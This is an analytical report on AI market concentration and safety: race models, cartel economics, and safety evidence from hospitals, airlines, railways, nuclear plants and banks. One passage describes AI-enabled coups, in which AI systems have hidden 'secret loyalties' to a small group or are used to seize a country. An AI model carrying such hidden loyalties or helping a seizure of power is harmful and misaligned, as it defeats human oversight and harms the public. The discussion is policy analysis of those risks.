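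Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas launched similar three-engined airliners in the early 1970s, but there were not enough buyers for both. They competed hard on price, and Lockheed lost about $2.5 billion before announcing in 1981 that it would stop making them. McDonnell Douglas gradually fell behind and merged with Boeing in 1997. European governments lent Airbus money until it could compete, and without that support the industry would probably have had a single Western maker.

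Cross-subsidy also kept competitors alive in search and cloud computing. Microsoft's internet business lost more than $2 billion a year around 2010, but profits from Windows and Office paid for Bing. Bing remained a competitor to Google after Yahoo handed its search results over to Microsoft. In cloud computing, Amazon, Google and Microsoft cut prices within days of one another in 2014, and HP closed its public cloud less than two years later. Google's cloud business lost $5.6 billion in 2020 but stayed open, and it made its first quarterly profit in 2023. Without Google's advertising profits, the cloud market might now have two large companies instead of three.

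These industries suggest that the number of frontier developers will eventually fall, probably to between two and four. But they took 12 to 25 years to consolidate, and 2030 is only eight years after ChatGPT's launch. AI may consolidate faster, since a new model can become outdated within months. Governments may slow consolidation by supporting their own companies. China has backed newcomers in memory chips and airliners, and it has stronger reasons to do so in AI.

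### A forecast for 2030

Published forecasts are little help. Prediction markets mostly cover which company will have the best model on a certain date, rather than how many others will be close behind. Goldstein and Salib describe a world in 2045 with four leading AI companies, each with $10 trillion in yearly revenue and a profit margin of about 1 percent, but they offer it as an illustration, not a forecast.

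Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended a trend line to predict when open-weight models would catch up with closed ones. On the predicted date, Raschka found that the best open-weight model was still 93 days behind. Mozilla's figures show a similar trend, with the length of task that open models can handle doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If those rates continued, the gap would close in less than a year, but Dborin's missed prediction is a reason not to rely on such extrapolations.

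The estimates below are judgements made for this reference, not the results of a statistical model. They use the six-month rule and are for the end of 2030.

| Frontier developers | Worldwide | Outside China |
|---|---|---|
| One or two | 15–25% | 20–30% |
| Three to six | 50–60% | 60–70% |
| Seven or more | 20–30% | 5–15% |

Three to six frontier developers is the most likely range because budgets are growing with the market, which limits the room for newcomers, while followers still catch up within months. One or two would probably require either a leader keeping most of the benefit of AI-led research or a funding crisis that removed several developers at once. Seven or more is quite plausible worldwide, since Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai could all be at the frontier together. The six-month rule also makes the count fluctuate, so it could be off by one or two on any given day.

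If the number of frontier developers falls, cross-subsidised pricing will probably cause between a tenth and a quarter of the exits. Those developers would have stayed if their richer rivals had charged enough to cover their own costs. Small independents are the most likely to leave for this reason. The other exits seem more likely to result from the rising cost of research, weak models or the loss of key staff, though a price war could still push out a company that was already in trouble.

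Cross-subsidy also adds developers, so on balance it could reduce concentration, contrary to what critics fear. If Google, Meta and Amazon each had to fund their models from AI sales alone, some of them would probably leave the frontier before OpenAI did.

The frontier would be more likely to shrink to one or two developers if an OpenAI fundraising round failed or if Meta or Amazon decided to stop building its own top models. A widening gap between leaders and followers on private tests would also make this more likely, especially if the followers had bought more computing power and still fallen behind. Seven or more developers would be more likely to remain if a new company reached the frontier on a budget of a few billion dollars. Evidence of deliberate predatory pricing should raise the estimated share of exits caused by cross-subsidy more than the estimated chance of concentration, because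 the developers driven out by such pricing might have left anyway.

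## In theory, do fewer developers make a safer race?

In most models of AI races, a catastrophe is less likely with fewer developers. But the catastrophe in these models is an accident caused by haste, and the main argument for having more developers is about who ends up with power.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.6 scores 0.3, and loses to a weaker but more reckless team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.5. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes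 a disaster.

A team's pay-off is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 – e if a rival's AI works, where e measures hostility between teams. If e is 0, teams do not mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose all the teams choose the same s, and one of them considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it also runs an extra risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one time in n. The team has no reason to change its safety when the gain and the loss are equal:

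se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least as large as en, teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 – µ/(en). With e and µ both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 percent chance of disaster, and five teams choose 0.2, which gives an 80 percent chance. Cutting corners improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But a team with more rivals is less likely to win, so it worries less about what happens if it wins.

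Hostility matters as much as the number of teams, because the formula multiplies e by n. Halving e to 0.5 lowers the risk to 60 percent for five teams and to zero for two.

The table applies the formulas from all three versions of the model to a bitter race and to a milder one in which capability counts for more.

| What each team knows | Bitter race (e = 1, µ = 1): two teams / five teams | Milder race (e = 0.5, µ = 4): two teams / five teams |
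|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% / 80% | 0% / 0% |
| Only its own | 67% / 83% | 4.7% / 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 67% / 83% | 12% / 27% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a team that knows a rival is close behind can take few precautions without being overtaken. In the milder race, however, five teams are slightly safer than two when each knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks and the best of five is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

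### Newer models

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. In the model, each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable, and a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all.

| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
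|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three under a common speed limit | 69 months | 6% |

The 75 percent is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparisons are more useful than the levels. A laboratory gets the full benefit of arriving sooner but counts only its own share of the danger it adds. With more laboratories, that share is smaller and there are more rivals to take business from. In another version, where each new laboratory brings its own extra danger, laboratories may race less hard as their number grows beyond three, but total risk still rises in Gan's examples.

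Going from three laboratories to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while a speed limit on all three lowers it by 69 points. Concentration would therefore help most if it made such a limit easier to agree on. If only one of the three slows to the agreed speed, the risk falls to 57 percent.

Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the same pace without an agreement if each published all its discoveries immediately, since none could get ahead. In practice, laboratories publish later and less completely, and publishing would also help foreign competitors.

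### Would a promise to hold back last?

Economists who study cartels have a standard condition for when competitors can keep a costly promise without a contract. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, derive it for prices. Suppose n equal firms share $100 a year by keeping prices high. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole $100 for one year, after which trust collapses and nobody makes a profit again. If each firm values a dollar next year at δ dollars today, keeping the promise is worth:

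(100/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 100 / (n(1 – δ))

This is at least $100 only if δ is at least 1 – 1/n. Two firms can sustain the promise if each values next year's dollar at 50 cents or more, while five firms must each value it at 80 cents or more.

In AI, the promise might be to finish safety tests before releasing a model, and cheating would mean releasing early to win customers. The analogy is imperfect because a disaster would also hurt the firm that cheated, which gives firms another reason to keep the promise.

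In theory, the condition is easy to meet. Ten firms could keep a promise to one another if each values next year's dollar at 90 cents. But if cheating takes two years to discover and punish, what matters is the value of a dollar two years away, which is 81 cents, and only five firms could keep the promise. With a three-year delay, the value falls to 73 cents and the limit to three firms.

The calculation also assumes that the firms are identical, that no newcomer can enter and that the competition never ends. Ivaldi and colleagues show how restraint becomes harder without such assumptions:

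- **Unequal firms.** A firm with 10 percent of the market has little to lose, so it must value next year's dollar at 90 cents even if it has only one rival. A large firm is hard to punish. If one of two firms has four times the other's capacity, the threshold is 80 cents, the same as for five equal firms.
- **Hidden cheating.** A firm that loses its customers may not know whether a rival cheated or demand collapsed. If demand collapses 30 percent of the time, two firms need 71 cents. If it collapses more than half the time, they cannot sustain the promise at all.
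- **A decisive prize.** If there is a 40 percent chance each year that one of two firms will make a breakthrough that drives out the other, they need 83 cents. At 50 percent, no promise can last.

Differences in wealth could make both rich and poor developers less likely to show restraint. A developer that may run out of money next year has less reason to protect its future profits, and a rich one can withstand any price war its rivals start to punish it. Two unequal, secretive developers close to a breakthrough could find restraint harder than five similar ones in a slower race.

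Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, add the risk of disaster to a game between two firms. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, and if either firm's AI gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Suppose profits grow by 20 percent a year if both firms race and by 10 percent if both stay at the safe speed. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster below 10 percent a year, the extra growth outweighs the danger for them, and no promise to stay at the safe speed will hold. Above 10 percent, such a promise can hold, but they may still race if each expects the other to. So even two firms will race if both think the danger is small.

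Secrecy also makes restraint harder in this model. Suppose the risk is 15 percent a year, firms discount future profits at 30 percent, and a firm's own progress would raise its profits by 50 percent a year if its rival stood still. Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that a promise can last only if neither firm can keep a new AI model hidden for more than about 22 months. If the risk is 12 percent, the limit falls to about eight months.

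Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous, because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot react to one another. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond over time, so seeing what a rival is doing lets them react quickly to a broken promise.

### What changes when there are fewer developers?

Fewer developers could mean fewer parties to an agreement, a larger lead for the front-runner or more money for safety. These changes need not happen together.

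Having fewer developers makes a promise easier to keep. It is also supposed to make a promise easier to agree on, though Ivaldi and colleagues say there is little economic research on that point. In Gan's model, rivals are also more likely to copy a developer that slows down a little when there are fewer of them. If there are two developers, the other always slows too, but if there are five, the others slow only if the prize for winning is worth more than 15 times what each developer would have without it.

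A larger lead lets the front-runner take more care. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when everyone's capability is known, the winner's safety level equals its lead divided by the hostility between teams (e), up to a maximum of 1. The average lead is a third of µ with two teams and a sixth with five. But the effect of an exit depends on who leaves. If hostility is 1 and five teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the winner's safety level is 0.1. It stays at 0.1 if the three weakest teams drop out, but rises to 0.5 if only the runner-up does. A price war that removed only small independent developers would therefore do little to let the leader slow down.

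One developer's lead can also make the others more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people who had fallen behind in the experiment chose unsafe development more often. A developer losing a price war might do the same.

The effect of extra money on safety depends on how many developers are racing. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, the extra resources can also make AGI safer, but above a critical number of firms they make it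 more dangerous. Above that number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a rival's disaster would hurt them whether or not they took part.

Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. A price war might also limit the number, but it would cost the developers money in the meantime.

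### The price war itself could be the dangerous part

Suppose five developers each spend $2 billion a year on safety, or $10 billion in total. In a two-year price war, each protects the research that wins customers and cuts its safety spending to $0.4 billion a year, for a total of $2 billion. Two developers survive and each spend $6 billion a year, or $12 billion in total. The price war has reduced safety spending by $16 billion, and the survivors need eight years to make it up. The loss is smaller if the five had been duplicating one another's work, but larger if the most dangerous systems arrive within those eight years.

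In Gan's model, safety knowledge protects every later generation of AI, so timing matters a great deal. Under its assumptions, a year with no computing power set aside for safety research would leave the danger at each later stage about two-thirds higher than after a normal year. Three quarters of the danger in a full-speed race comes in the last three of its 18 months, so the surviving developers might have little time to catch up.

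A price war could also slow the race by leaving less money for training and experiments. The work of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies that poorer developers would reach AGI later, but that their AGI could be more dangerous if there were only a few of them. Whether a price war makes AI more dangerous therefore depends on how many developers are fighting it and which spending they cut first.

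### The case for more developers

A larger number of developers can try a wider range of safety methods. Suppose each developer has an independent 10 percent chance of building a system with a dangerous hidden flaw. With two developers, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one does so and a 1 percent chance that both do. With five, the chance is 41 percent for at least one and 0.001 percent for all five. Fewer developers are safer if one flawed system is enough to cause a catastrophe, but more are safer if sound systems can contain a flawed one. If all the developers use the same methods and would therefore share any flaw, the risk is 10 percent however many there are.

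Competitors also watch one another. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that competitors have both the expertise and the motive to expose one another's misconduct. They may also publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, or build safer systems if customers can tell the difference. A monopolist would have less reason to do any of this.

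Forethought worries most about the power of a proposed project that would merge all Western AGI development, probably with close ties to the American government. The project would control more advanced AI than any single company does now. With no Western competitor, it would have little reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have less to defend themselves with.

At worst, a few people might use AI to seize a country. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how this could happen even in an established democracy. A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, and soldiers or officials can refuse. An AI workforce could be loyal to its leaders alone, or its makers could give it secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A small group might also have sole access to AI that is better than any human at strategy, weapons design and hacking. The paper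 lists concentration between AI projects as one cause of this. It recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and that developers share their best systems with more than one outside body.

Supporters of a single project reply that it would end the race among Western companies, and that its combined computing power might give it a large enough lead over China to slow down at the most dangerous point. One project should also be easier to protect from spies than several. To keep it from gaining too much power, the law could limit what the project may do and let many companies adapt and sell its models. Having several developers would not fully protect against a coup either, because the leaders of any one of them might attempt it.

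Forethought accepts that a single project would probably reduce racing within the West, but thinks regulation could achieve much of the same benefit. It expects China to respond by speeding up its own programme and trying harder to steal the project's models. It also doubts that legal limits would last, because such a powerful project could ignore them, whereas competing companies must keep offering access to survive. Its best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good, though it calls this very uncertain. Forethought's later *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines another way to divide control, in which several governments run a project jointly.

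These objections are strongest against having only one developer. If the number fell from six to three, governments could still buy from independent suppliers and each developer would still have expert rivals watching it, unless the three shared owners or depended on the same cloud company. A fall from two to one would remove both protections, and earlier exits or a common speed limit might already have achieved most of the reduction in racing.

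## Are safety-critical industries with fewer firms safer?

Having fewer firms has not reliably made dangerous industries safer. How firms compete seems to matter more than how many there are, and competition does the most harm when customers can see the price but not the danger. The evidence is indirect because changes in the number of firms usually coincide with new owners, prices or rules.

### Two experiments in English hospitals

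England's public hospitals treat patients free of charge. In 1991 the government made them compete for contracts from the public bodies that paid for care, and the hospitals negotiated prices with these buyers. The buyers knew how long patients waited but had almost no comparable information on how well each hospital treated them.

Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, used deaths after heart attacks to measure quality that buyers could not see. They compared hospitals that had many rivals nearby with hospitals that had few, as the government first promoted competition and then discouraged it. Hospitals facing more competition had shorter waiting times but higher death rates. In a 2003 version of the study, Propper and colleagues found that the gap in death rates was widest around 1995, when competition was strongest. By their estimate, the extra deaths linked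 to competition outweighed the benefit of better medical technology. They could not rule out that hospitals had improved other services, for which patients were more willing to switch hospitals.

The government tried competition again in 2006, this time with a fixed price for each treatment, a choice of hospital for patients and more published information about quality. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) compared about 160 hospitals in 2003 and 2007. Heart-attack patients were more likely to die where hospitals had more rivals before the reform, but less likely to afterwards. A 10 percent lower score on the local concentration index was associated with a 2.46 percent lower death rate, or about a third of a percentage point off an average of 13.2 percent. Hospitals with more rivals did not spend more to achieve this. The final version of the study found that heart-attack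 survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals with the most competition than at those with the least, according to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016).

Later studies of the same reform are less favourable. *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality* (Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues, 2018) followed almost 600,000 emergency patients between 2002 and 2010. Deaths after hip fractures fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from an average of 3.5 percent, but the effects on deaths after heart attacks and strokes could have been due to chance. *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS* (Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani, 2021) found that public hospitals with more rivals provided worse hip and knee replacements, probably because the fixed price did not cover the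 cost of these operations, so hospitals would have lost more money by attracting more patients.

Between England's two periods of hospital competition, the government merged many hospitals, and the typical local market went from seven hospitals to five. Propper (2018), in *Competition in health care*, reviews a study that followed the merged hospitals for up to eight years. Their clinical results, waiting times and productivity did not improve, and their finances got worse. Governments avoid closing hospitals in constituencies they might lose at the next election, so the researchers could separate the effect of merging from the problems that usually lead to a merger. Of the evidence here, this study comes closest to testing whether having fewer providers improves safety.

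### When customers see the price but not the danger

The two periods of competition fit a rule that the economists Robert Dorfman and Peter Steiner worked out in 1954. Suppose a firm can spend more on each sale to improve the product. If it also sets its own price, its most profitable choice is:

quality spending / price = η / ε

Here η is the percentage gain in sales from spending 1 percent more on quality, and ε is the percentage loss of sales from charging 1 percent more. More rivals make customers quicker to leave over price, so ε rises. Suppose it rises from 2 to 5. If customers cannot judge quality, η stays at 0.2 and the firm cuts its quality spending from 10 percent of the price to 4 percent. If customers can judge quality, they will also be quicker to leave over poor quality, so η rises too. If η rises to 1, the firm increases its quality spending from 10 percent of the price to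 20 percent.

When the government fixes the price, a hospital can attract patients only through quality, and the rule becomes:

quality spending / price = η × profit margin

Suppose the price is $100 per patient and everything except quality costs $70. If η is 0.2, the hospital spends $5 per patient on quality. If competition raises η to 1, the hospital spends $15. But if the price is $70, the hospital gains nothing from another patient and has no financial reason to spend on quality. This would explain why competition did not help hip and knee replacements.

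Propper warns that nobody has worked out how much of the improvement after 2006 came from fixed prices and how much from patient choice, published information or private competitors. The contrast with the 1990s is still useful for AI, because an AI price war looks more like that period. Developers publish their prices, and customers can test a model's speed and accuracy, but they can't easily tell whether the developer looked hard for rare but dangerous behaviour. A developer whose customers will leave over a small price difference has good reason to save money on that search.

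Publishing safety results would probably improve safety less in AI than it did in hospitals. A patient who picks a better hospital is less likely to die, but a business that picks a safer model gets only a tiny share of the benefit if the danger is to everyone.

### Airlines short of money

American airlines faced a similar change in 1978, when Congress ended government control of fares. According to Rose, an economist who studied the results, airlines had competed on service while fares were fixed, and people feared that competing on price would lead them to cut whatever passengers were least likely to notice, including safety.

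Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether less profitable airlines had more accidents, using 35 large American carriers between 1957 and 1986. The main equation was:

expected accidents = flights × exp(–0.97 × last year's profit margin + …)

The model's other terms control for the year, flight length, the airline's experience, and foreign and Alaskan routes. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher went with 7.4 percent fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million flights instead of 3.42. That estimate is only borderline statistically significant. But the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with itself in other years, so it probably isn't just due to good managers producing both profits and safety.

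The link was strongest at the smaller airlines in the sample and absent at the largest. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that safety inspectors may watch them more closely. If AI works the same way, a price war would harm safety most at small independent developers. But we can't estimate the size of that harm from the airline figures, because OpenAI's losses are far larger relative to its revenue than is normal for an airline.

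A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found a less straightforward link between profit and safety. According to Brigham Young University, whose researcher Peter Madsen carried out the study, the airlines were safest when their profits were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10 percent deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident. Managers may be most tempted to cut spending on safety when they are close to a target. An AI developer preparing to sell shares, or to meet the conditions for its next round of funding, could be in that position.

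Neither study measured the effect of having fewer airlines. Rose found no rise in accident risk after 1978, but took no position on whether ending fare control was a good idea. Ian Savage, a transport economist, notes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, though passengers might be expected to reward safer ones. He argues that market failures keep the main airlines at much the same level of safety, when in theory some should sell extra safety at a higher price.

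### The break-up of British Rail

From 1994 the British government split British Rail, which had run both the tracks and the trains, into about 100 organisations and sold them. Many people feared that inexperienced companies would enter the industry and that some safety work would be neglected because no company was clearly responsible for it.

Evans (2007), in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, took the accident rates from 1967 until the break-up, extended their downward trends and compared the results with what happened over the next nine or ten years.

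| Type of accident after the break-up | Expected from British Rail's trend | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents to individuals, excluding trespassers | 319 | 209 |
| Fatal collisions, derailments and overruns | 10.8 | 9 |
| Fatal collisions with road vehicles | 43.5 | 28 |
| Other significant train accidents, mostly non-fatal | 1,146 | 915 |

The first and last differences are too large to be explained by chance. They do not prove that the break-up made railways safer, because better technology or a stronger regulator might have sped up the improvement even without it. Evans's updated figures show a continuing long-term fall in deaths from train accidents.

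Many British people remember it differently because of two crashes. In 1999, 31 people died in a collision at Ladbroke Grove in London. A year later, a train derailed on a cracked rail at Hatfield and four people died. Railtrack owned the track by then and paid contractors to maintain it. The Evatt Foundation, an Australian think tank, writes that the rail was due for replacement the following month. Railtrack and its engineers would probably have replaced it much sooner if they could have agreed on a time during the busy summer. Railtrack's chief executive later told members of parliament that "there is a conflict between performance and safety".

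The journalist Christian Wolmar argued that neither crash would have happened under British Rail. Evans accepts that this is plausible but points out that British Rail might have had other accidents instead, and there is no way to know whether it would have.

Safety also became more expensive. Smith's *Are Britain's railways costing too much?* (2004) explains that the industry made large savings at first, but after the Hatfield crash it had to reconsider how much maintenance and renewal the track needed. Railtrack was insolvent within a year of the crash. Evans's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (OECD, 2010) reports that the railway safety inspectorate grew from about 70 staff in 1994 to 200 in 2006. Britain may have kept its railways safe after the break-up partly by paying for many more inspectors.

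The same work reviews research from other countries. Japan's accident rate kept falling after the country privatised its national railway in 1987. In the 1960s, American railways with money troubles neglected their tracks, and derailments rose sharply. Safety improved after 1980, when the government let them set their own prices and their profits recovered, but a new federal safety agency was also enforcing higher standards. Rune Elvik's wider 2006 review of 25 studies of road, rail and air transport found no sign that economic deregulation had made transport less safe. Governments had usually kept their safety rules and sometimes tightened them.

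The British case is better evidence about the effects of splitting up a single system than about the number of competitors. Railtrack and its contractors each did part of a job that British Rail had done alone, and they did not compete with each other. The closest parallel in AI is the division of work between a developer, the cloud company that runs its model and the business that builds a product on it. A merger between two developers would not change that division.

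### Nuclear plants under new owners

Starting in the late 1990s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and regulated utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to independent power companies. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at reactors that utilities sold with changes at those they kept, using measures that included unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' radiation exposure. Safety improved after the sales, even though the reactors produced more electricity. Hausman's summary of the research, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, concludes slightly more cautiously that safety had not worsened and may have improved.

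The new owners had a financial reason to prevent faults. When a reactor shuts down, an owner that depends on electricity sales loses income, whereas a regulated utility could often still recover its costs from customers. The incentive to prevent a meltdown is weaker, because American law caps what the owner would have to pay the public and a bankrupt owner could not pay much.

The sales also concentrated the industry. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) reports that the three largest companies came to control a third of American nuclear capacity. It links deregulation and consolidation to a 10 percent improvement in operating performance, mainly because reactors spent less time shut down. Shorter shutdowns could mean better management or rushed maintenance, but Hausman's results make rushed maintenance less likely. Neither study can separate the effect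 of larger owners from that of market prices, and the industry's self-policing body monitored all the plants throughout.

An AI developer has a similar reason to prevent failures that interrupt its service or embarrass its customers. But a model can hide its mistakes, or help someone build a weapon, without interrupting service. Competition could therefore make AI more reliable from day to day without making a catastrophe less likely.

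### Banks and other people's losses

Bank failures hurt many people besides the owners, so banking is closer to AI in this respect than hospitals or airlines are. Michael Keeley argued in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) that competition leads banks to take more risks because it leaves them with less to lose.

Suppose a bank can earn a safe $2 million, or take a gamble that earns $10 million half the time and otherwise ruins it. If the bank fails and the government repays the depositors, the owners lose only the bank's future profits, worth V million dollars. In millions, the safe choice is worth 2 + V and the gamble is worth half of 10 + V, so the owners will play safe only if V is more than 6. If new competitors reduce V from 10 to 4, the owners will switch from the safe choice to the gamble.

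Keeley found evidence for this in large American banks during the 1970s and 1980s. Banks that investors valued more highly relative to their assets, which he took as a sign of market power, had more capital to absorb losses. They also paid lower interest rates on large uninsured deposits, so the depositors who stood to lose money evidently thought them safer.

John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, took the opposite view. They argued that banks with few competitors charge more for loans. Borrowers then need riskier projects to make borrowing worthwhile, so more of them default, and a bank can fail even though it took no extra risks itself.

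David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo (2010), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, showed how both effects can operate in the same market. Competition lowers interest rates, so fewer borrowers default, but banks also earn less from good loans to cover their losses on bad ones. The table gives a made-up example of a bank that lends $100 and loses half of any loan that goes bad. It ignores the bank's other costs.

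| Interest rate | Loans that go bad in a bad year | Income from good loans | Loss on bad loans | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (few banks) | 24% | $9.1 | $12.0 | –$2.9 |
| 8% (several) | 12% | $7.0 | $6.0 | +$1.0 |
| 5% (many) | 10% | $4.5 | $5.0 | –$0.5 |

The bank is safest in the middle row, so its risk of failure is U-shaped. The risk falls when a new competitor enters a very concentrated market and rises when one enters a crowded market.

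Empirical studies disagree on whether competition makes banks more or less stable. Diana Zigraiova and Tomas Havranek (2016), in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little relationship between the two on average. The results depended heavily on how researchers had measured each.

*The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Mark Carlson, Sergio Correia and Stephan Luck, 2022) supports Keeley with evidence from American banks in the late nineteenth century, before deposit insurance. A new national bank needed $50,000 of capital in a town of up to 6,000 people, but $100,000 in a slightly larger one. In towns with the lower requirement, existing banks lent more, took more risks and were more likely to fail. This is stronger evidence than most because an arbitrary population limit determined how much competition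 each bank faced.

Keeley's argument applies to AI more easily than Boyd and De Nicoló's. A developer close to running out of money has little to lose from a reckless release, while high AI prices give customers no obvious reason to use models more dangerously. But future profits restrain a firm only if it expects to lose them in a disaster, and a bank too big for the government to let fail may not expect that.

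### How far does this apply to AI?

| Industry | Change in structure | Safety measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| English hospitals, 1990s | More competition, negotiated prices | Deaths after heart attacks | Worse |
| English hospitals, from 2006 | More competition, fixed prices | Deaths after emergencies; quality of joint replacements | Deaths lower or unchanged; joint replacements worse |
| English hospital mergers | Typical local market cut from seven hospitals to five | Clinical results | No improvement |
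| American airlines, 1957–86 | None tested; profits rose and fell | Accidents | More after poor profits, mainly at smaller airlines |
| British railways, from 1994 | One organisation split into about 100 | Fatal and other serious accidents | No worse than the earlier trend |
| American nuclear plants | Almost half sold; three owners reached a third of capacity | Shutdowns, fires, radiation exposure | No worse, perhaps better |
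| American banks, 1800s | Easier entry | Bank failures | Worse |
| Banks, 31 studies | Various | Various measures of stability | Little effect on average |

The safety measures in the table mostly count events that happen often enough to compare, but catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose the chance of a meltdown was one in 10,000 per reactor per year, and new owners doubled it. The chance that 100 reactors would run for ten years without a meltdown would fall only from 90 percent to 82 percent. An industry could become twice as dangerous in this way without anyone being able to tell from its record. AI's record will be even less informative, because there are fewer than a dozen frontier developers and no past catastrophe to count.

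Averages are also unreliable when one event can outweigh all the others. After the break-up, British trains had fewer fatal collisions and derailments than expected, but these killed 59 people instead of the expected 40. More than half of them died at Ladbroke Grove. If the worst AI accident could be thousands of times worse than the typical one, a fall in the number of accidents would be very weak evidence that total harm had fallen.

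Researchers could count near misses instead of accidents, but those counts depend on how readily companies report them. Elvik noted that a company reporting many incidents may simply take safety more seriously. Rose found that large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable, although their accident record did not change with profits. A count of AI incidents could mislead in the same way, since a developer that investigates and publishes its failures will look worse than one that does neither.

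Airlines, railways and nuclear plants also had specialist safety inspectors with legal powers while their markets were changing. Frontier AI developers face much lighter supervision, so competition could do more harm in AI than it did in those industries.

A larger developer would have more to lose from a catastrophe, but not nearly enough to make it take the full damage into account. If a disaster did $100 trillion of damage, a developer worth $1.5 trillion could lose at most 1.5 percent of that. If it merged with an equally valuable rival, the most the combined company could lose would rise to 3 percent.

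## Are a few large firms easier to oversee?

AI developers would bear so little of the harm from a catastrophe that someone outside has to check their work. Checking is easier with fewer companies. An agency with 100 experts could assign 20 to each of five developers, but only two to each of 50. Punishing a company is harder when there are only five, because its customers may have nowhere else to go.

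A small group of firms may also do more to police itself. Suppose an accident at any firm costs the whole industry $10 billion, shared equally, and a $15 million inspection programme would cut the chance of an accident by one percentage point. The programme is worth $100 million to the industry. With five firms, each gains $20 million, so any of them would pay for the whole programme alone. With 50, each gains only $2 million and would rather let others pay. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that this is why small groups find it easier to cooperate. A larger group needs an organisation that can make every member contribute.

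Firms with fewer rivals may also be less tempted to break the rules. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research linking fiercer competition among carmakers to more cheating on emissions. But a few firms can agree to do no more than the rules require. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on making diesel exhaust cleaner than the law required.

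### How nuclear plants inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within the year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect every plant. Its teams, which include experienced staff on loan from other plants, watch people at work, question managers and rate the plant from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public, but its president shows them to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, so the head of a company with a poorly rated plant has to face peers who know about it.

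The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, treats INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the plant owners, because another serious accident at any plant might turn the public against all of them. American law also makes every owner contribute, currently up to about $166 million per reactor, if an accident does more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The industry's own insurer also considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums.

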